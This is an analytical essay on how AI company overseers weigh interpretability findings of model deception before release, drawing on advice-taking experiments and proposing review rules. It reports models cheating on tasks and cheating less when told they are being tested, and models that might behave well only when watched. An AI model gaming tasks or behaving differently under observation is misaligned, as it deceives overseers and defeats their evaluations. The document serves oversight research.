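Greenblatt himself gives the strongest reply to his argument, which is that researchers can use an internal signal to decide where to look for bad behaviour. If a model does something clearly harmful on one prompt in 10,000, testing 1,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of catching it. If an internal signal points to a group of prompts where the harm occurs one time in 100, testing 300 of them would have a 95% chance. The team could then show the harmful answer to overseers, who wouldn't need to trust the signal that led to it.

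Such a search also has to be fair. Redwood Research warns that researchers who push hard enough might make any model look misaligned. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced visible bad behaviour only by interfering with the model's activations, so an overseer could reasonably ask whether the model would behave that way without the interference.

A simple outside test avoids this problem. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task they could cheat on, and sometimes added a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

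Here the direction of the effect is clear, because Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was in a test. The size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks, since the author calls the work tentative and chose the change in wording that seemed most likely to be revealing. The test came from the author's own work on cheating, not from Anthropic's internal findings, but it is the kind of experiment needed to follow up on those findings, and people outside Anthropic can run it.

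This approach works only if researchers can bring out the bad behaviour. If a model behaves well whenever anyone is watching, the internal signal may be the only warning. Greenblatt suggests that a company could commit in advance to acting on such a signal.

### Understanding a model and approving it

Konrad, Adam and colleagues argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) that people expect too much from interpretability, because knowing how a model works doesn't settle whether to deploy it. In their view, approval should depend on the particular use, which should have defined limits. Independent parties should be able to check the results, somebody must monitor the system and answer for any harm, people it affects must be able to appeal, and the company must be ready to withdraw it. If any of these requirements isn't met, strength in the others can't make up for it.

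They compare this with how societies license surgeons. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to take away a surgeon's licence, and they don't need a theory of how her brain works before letting her operate. Even a model that developers fully understood could be unsuitable for a hospital that had no way to notice its mistakes.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal representations and how well its answers reflected them. Such a model could contain the right information and still give dangerous advice. An overseer who approved it because of its internal representations would be giving correct evidence too much weight.

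Their argument explains why a good interpretability report shouldn't be enough to approve a model, but a bad report could still be enough to stop one. A regulator can license a surgeon without understanding her mind, but proof that she planned to harm patients would be a good reason to refuse. Similarly, a correct finding that a model intends to deceive its users could justify holding it back even if it met every other requirement. The findings in Anthropic's cards were less clear than that, so the company could have taken them seriously and still released its models.

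### Commercial pressure

A company could also release a model despite a warning because waiting is expensive. Suppose overseers compare the cost of holding back a safe model with the harm of releasing an unsafe one. They should block a release when the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds

cost of holding back / (cost of holding back + harm of release).

If releasing an unsafe model is four times as bad as holding back a safe one, this threshold is 20%. An overseer might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, then see a finding that should raise this to 35%. If they give the finding a weight of only 0.4, their estimate will rise to 17% and they will release the model. Another overseer might accept the full 35%, but then a competitor launches a similar product, which makes holding back a safe model three times as bad as before. The threshold rises to 43%, and this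 overseer also releases the model.

The two decisions look the same from outside, but more convincing evidence of the same 35% risk could change only the first. The second overseer also has a conflict of interest if they count mainly the company's costs, because an unsafe model can harm people who gain nothing from an early launch.

OpenAI's account fits both explanations. Users' enthusiasm for the GPT-4o update was evidence that it was good and also a sign that it would be popular. OpenAI doesn't say which mattered more, or whether anyone was worried about a deadline.

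Anthropic shows signs of time pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model later that month. Anthropic says that the institute and another outside tester sent their findings "on fairly short notice". Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and was faster and cheaper.

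Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything, though, because both companies have accepted some commercial cost for safety. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, even though users in the trial had liked it. Anthropic admits that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, which must annoy paying customers. Both companies were responding to visible misbehaviour or dangerous abilities. The published accounts contain no equally clear case in which evidence from a model's internals led a company to accept such a cost.

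To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much risk the overseers saw before and after they read a finding, and how much risk would have led them to stop the release. If the overseers' estimates barely changed, they discounted the finding or doubted that it was right. If the estimates rose and the company released the model anyway, it did so because of how it weighed risk against delay.

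Pressure can also distort the estimates themselves, much as Chan's lenders avoided explanations that might have cost them money. Researchers could test for this by giving the same finding to people with no stake in the launch. They could also examine cases where overseers distrusted a model and then received reassuring evidence. Overseers who tend to cling to their first opinion should be slow to accept it, while those who want to launch should accept it quickly.

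Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already records some of the company's reasoning. It breaks the risk from misalignment into separate claims, rates them with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If the report gave each rating both with and without the evidence from the model's internals, readers could see how much that evidence changed the rating. They could then compare the ratings with the final decision to see whether the company had doubted the evidence or had believed it and released the model anyway.

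## Experiments that changed how people use advice and explanations

To judge a remedy for ignored evidence, researchers need to know both how often people accept correct evidence and how often they reject incorrect evidence. Many experiments measure only one of these rates.

### Seeing the advice before forming an opinion

If people discount advice because they favour their own opinions, giving them the advice before they form an opinion might help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* by asking students how many calories various foods contained.

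In the first study, with 67 students, one group estimated the calories in a food such as an orange, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other group saw six estimates of the calories in a food identified only as "D" and answered from those alone.

The students who didn't know the food were off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for those who knew it. The students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. They had six estimates, including their own, but were about as accurate as if they had averaged two of them chosen at random. Both groups would have done better by averaging all six, which gave an error of about 55 calories.

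In the second study, nobody wrote down a first estimate, but the 45 students who knew the food still did worse than the 44 who didn't (76.0 compared with 66.1), apparently because they had formed an opinion anyway. Asking overseers to keep an open mind until they have read the interpretability report may therefore achieve little if they already know which model it describes and how well that model did in other tests.

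The third study hid the name of the food only until students had made an estimate from the advice. When they learned the name, they changed about 80% of their estimates, but their average error rose only from 63.9 to 66.2. Students who had known the food from the start had an average error of 78.2. An overseer might likewise read the findings about an unnamed model and estimate the risk before learning which model it is and seeing its other results.

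These studies show that people can make better use of ordinary advice, but not what happens when the advice is bad. In the paper's example, one adviser thought an orange had 320 calories, while the other estimates ranged from 50 to 140. Even someone who doesn't know that the food is an orange can see that 320 is far from the other estimates. But if every adviser had made the same mistake, only someone who knew the food could have noticed. An overseer who sees only a single probe score similarly has nothing to check it against.

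Overseers may also dislike this procedure. Students who didn't know the food were less confident in their answers, even though they were more accurate. In the third study, learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60% without improving their accuracy.

### Thinking before accepting the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to solve the opposite problem of people accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended replacements and gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

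In some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these extra steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick decisions and prompt people to think. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

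| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers when the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The third row is calculated from the two above it and the AI's accuracy, so its figures are approximate. They suggest that forced thinking helped people resist wrong suggestions but made them slightly less likely to benefit from right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed.

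If the implied figures are right, forced thinking raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. The 5-point loss could easily be due to chance, so this threshold is very uncertain. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that forced thinking would help people use perfect evidence.

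People also handled wrong suggestions best when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Forced thinking was most helpful to people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, reducing how often they followed the AI's mistakes from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance.

### When an early opinion helps

These experiments seem to support opposite procedures. One design that Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce overreliance made people decide before seeing the advice, but Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that deciding first was harmful. Forming an early opinion gives people something to check the advice against, but it can also make them reluctant to change their minds.

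Whether it helps overall depends on how good the opinion is compared with the advice. When the simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient, people working alone were right 49% of the time, so their opinions were worth protecting. In the calorie studies, a student's own estimate was one of six about equally good estimates, so it deserved only about a sixth of the weight.

People's own judgment also offers less protection on hard questions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography with an AI's help. About half of them saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. When the profession was easy to guess, the highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI. This benefit disappeared as the professions became harder to guess, and on the hardest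 ones the highlights may have had the opposite effect.

It is hard to judge whether a language model is deceptive, so an overseer's first impression might do little to help them spot a mistaken finding, yet still make it harder for them to accept a correct one.

A company could vary the order in which overseers see the evidence. Some could read the interpretability evidence first, while others studied the model's behaviour and wrote down an estimate of the risk before seeing that evidence. If the two groups reached very different conclusions, the company would know to investigate why. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, but it would at least prevent all the overseers from starting with the same opinion.

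### Stating the source's track record

People who doubt a source may need to know how often it is right. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Telling people how accurate a source was made them use its advice more, for all three kinds of source. They also made more use of advice from more accurate sources.

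Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but this didn't lead them to use those systems' advice more. Overseers could similarly think highly of a tool in general and still make little use of its findings. Figures on its accuracy might help, especially if they come from models similar to the one under review.

However, overseers can't use a track record to identify which findings are wrong. It makes people rely more on everything an accurate source reports, including its occasional mistakes. The benefit usually outweighs the harm if the source is very accurate. Accuracy figures may also not be enough to make people rely on a source as much as they should, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment saw how accurate their AI was and still gave it too little weight.

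### Making people more willing to use algorithms

Other interventions try to make people like algorithms more. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If willingness to use algorithms follows a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention was more willing than 59% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked better, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, or 71%.

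Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of presenting the task as more objective. Both changes might make overseers take a probe more seriously, but they would work equally well for a bad probe. We can therefore learn little from the average effect about whether people would reject a wrong finding.

### Matching explanations to a person's trust

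Explanations can often make people accept an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to avoid this by giving people an explanation supporting the AI's advice only when they trusted the AI too little.

Each participant worked through 30 questions. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, while doctors diagnosed fictional patients.

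The doctors' mistakes were closely related to how much they trusted the AI. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then gave people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. They tried this first with a simulated AI and then with a real language model, Llama 3.1. The Llama trial used science questions and had 30 people in each group. The figures below cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

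| | No adaptation | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice when trust was low | 34.9% | 55.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice when trust was high | 43.6% | 57.6% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A supporting explanation might also have led distrustful people to accept more wrong advice, and a warning might have led trusting people to reject more correct advice. To check for this, Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of both errors across the low-trust and high-trust cases. The total fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percentage points, so the benefit outweighed any such harm.

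Supporting explanations worked less well when people saw them every time, and they made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people trusted the explanations less because they constantly saw misleading ones.

Extra time may account for some of the benefit, because people who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance among people with high trust, consistent with the results of Buçinca and colleagues. Showing distrustful people the message "AI is thinking..." before the advice did not help.

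This method would be harder to use in a release review. The participants learned the right answer every time, which gave them a basis for their trust, but overseers may never learn whether a model was deceptive. The interpretability team would also have to ask overseers how much they trusted the tool, because the researchers could predict trust only moderately well from the participants' and the AI's earlier answers.

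An overseer may also have good reasons for low trust. If a probe has never worked on models of this size, the team should test it further before trying to persuade anyone. Choosing different arguments for different overseers also gives the team a way to manipulate them. The researchers warn about this and recommend telling people that the system is modelling their trust.

### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

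An interpretability team could also report less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would be useful. This group saw only "No advice available" on two decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

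Among the 115 people who rated their financial expertise highest, those whose AI had sometimes given no advice accepted its final advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the missing advice.

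The AI's occasional silences seem to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. When their first answers were wrong, both groups initially accepted the AI's correction about 60% of the time. Later, the rate was 67.2% in the group with silences and 41.4% in the other. The self-rated experts also found the advice less tiring when the AI sometimes stayed silent, though this explained only a small part of the difference in acceptance.

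Overseers probably think of themselves as experts, so they too might tire of a tool that comments on everything. But Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when the adviser stayed silent, so their experiment can't show what happens when an adviser stays silent because it is unsure. All the advice was also sound, so they could not measure whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

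Omissions are risky in a safety review because overseers may take them as good news. If a probe gives no clear result, the team should report that they ran it and that it didn't settle the question.

### Officials who valued public programmes

Government officials who use evidence to decide what to fund are more like overseers than students estimating calories are. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, recruited 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involved evidence about public programmes. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one.

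The descriptions included how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an earlier step towards it. For example, a programme might increase clicks on an advertisement for a health group, but only one in 100 clicks might lead someone to join. The researchers randomly varied these facts between officials and combined them into a single measure of impact.

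Officials were willing to pay only about 2.1 times as much for a programme with ten times the impact. Reasonable preferences may explain some of this gap, since officials may also care about who benefits or whether a programme is politically feasible. But preferences can't explain all of it, because officials' valuations changed when the researchers presented the information differently.

When officials saw a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side, they were willing to pay about 3.9 times as much for ten times the impact. With a calculator that converted each possible budget into an annual cost per person helped, the figure was 3.4. The calculator used only facts already in the description. Toma and Bell also tested 500 members of the public. Using both aids together raised their figure from 1.6 to 4.0.

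Both aids worked mainly by lowering people's valuations of weak programmes, and hardly changed their valuations of the strongest. The experiment had no correct or incorrect evidence, so it can't provide the two rates. But the aids did make officials better at distinguishing strong evidence from weak, which is more useful than making them more impressed by all evidence.

Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they later valued a programme without one, so a company would probably need to include the aid in every review. The choices in the survey were hypothetical, and only 13% of invited officials completed it.

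An interpretability report could use both ideas. It could show a probe's result beside the same probe's results on one model known to be deceptive and another known to be honest. It could also include the calculation that overseers would otherwise do themselves, such as how far a flag should raise their estimate of the risk.

### Deciding in advance which finding would block a release

Even with these remedies, overseers can read a correct finding and set it aside. A company could prevent this by deciding before a test which result would stop the release. An overseer who gives the finding too little weight would then have less influence on the outcome. The rule would also help when an overseer believes the finding but faces commercial pressure to release the model anyway.

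This is an argument for such rules, not an experimental result. One clear weakness is that blocking every flagged model means acting on incorrect findings as well as correct ones. With the earlier tool that wrongly flags 10% of safe models, the rule would block 95 safe models in every 1,000 models, along with 45 of the 50 unsafe ones.

The company could instead hold each flagged model for a second test and block its release only if that test flags it too. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, this rule would block about 40 unsafe models and 10 safe ones. It would avoid most of the false alarms but let through four or five more unsafe models. The second test should use a different kind of evidence so that it doesn't repeat the first test's mistakes.

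A company must also keep to its rule when doing so becomes difficult. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this approach. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

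The change shows that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself. It doesn't show that Anthropic ignored an interpretability finding, because the old commitment concerned a model's capabilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and its changelog lists four further versions by 8 July 2026.

A company should be able to correct a rule based on a faulty tool, so frequent revisions aren't necessarily bad. But the company could require that any change apply only to later models, or that somebody outside the launch team approve it. Version 3.0 provides for external review of the company's risk reports, and a reviewer could check whether a release followed the rule in force when testing began.

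### A hypothetical release review

Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it is deceptive. Its probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. Before running the probe, the company writes down that a flag will delay the release until a separate behavioural test is complete, and which result of that test would block the release.

Two overseers learn that the probe has flagged the model, but not the model's name or its other test results. Their report gives the probe's record, its scores for one honest and one deceptive model, and the calculated risk of 83%, assuming a starting risk of 5%. Two other overseers first study the model's behaviour and write down their own estimates, then see the same report.

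All four then rate their trust in the probe. Those with low trust read the best evidence that the finding is right, and those with very high trust read the best reasons it might be wrong. Everyone then sees all the evidence and gives a final estimate.

| Step | Tested | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Read the finding before learning which model it concerns | Students used ordinary advice better (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel) | That it works for one technical finding, and that overseers would still catch a wrong one |
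| Estimate the risk before seeing the finding | People followed fewer wrong suggestions, in results that combined this step with two others (Buçinca and colleagues) | That overseers' first estimates would be good enough to help |
| State the probe's record | People used advice more, especially from accurate sources (Cillo and colleagues) | That the record applies to this model |
| Show comparison models and a calculated risk | Similar aids made officials more sensitive to a programme's impact (Toma and Bell) | That the aids work for probabilities of deception |
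| Match explanations to trust | People accepted more correct advice at low trust and rejected more wrong advice at high trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | That it works when overseers never learn the right answer |
| Fix the consequences of a flag in advance | An argument only | That the rule improves decisions and that the company keeps to it |

Suppose the two overseers who read the finding first put the risk at 75%, while the two who started with the model's behaviour put it at 30%. The rule delays the release at either estimate, so nobody has to settle the disagreement before the behavioural test. The company can ask the second pair what made them doubt the probe, and design the test to check it.

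The steps could also interfere with each other. For example, overseers might trust a calculated risk of 83% so much that they ignore the reasons the probe could be wrong. The company could test for this by rehearsing the review on models with known faults and mixing some incorrect findings with the correct ones. If it had time for only one step, providing the comparison models and calculated risk would be sensible, because similar aids helped working officials and take little time to read.
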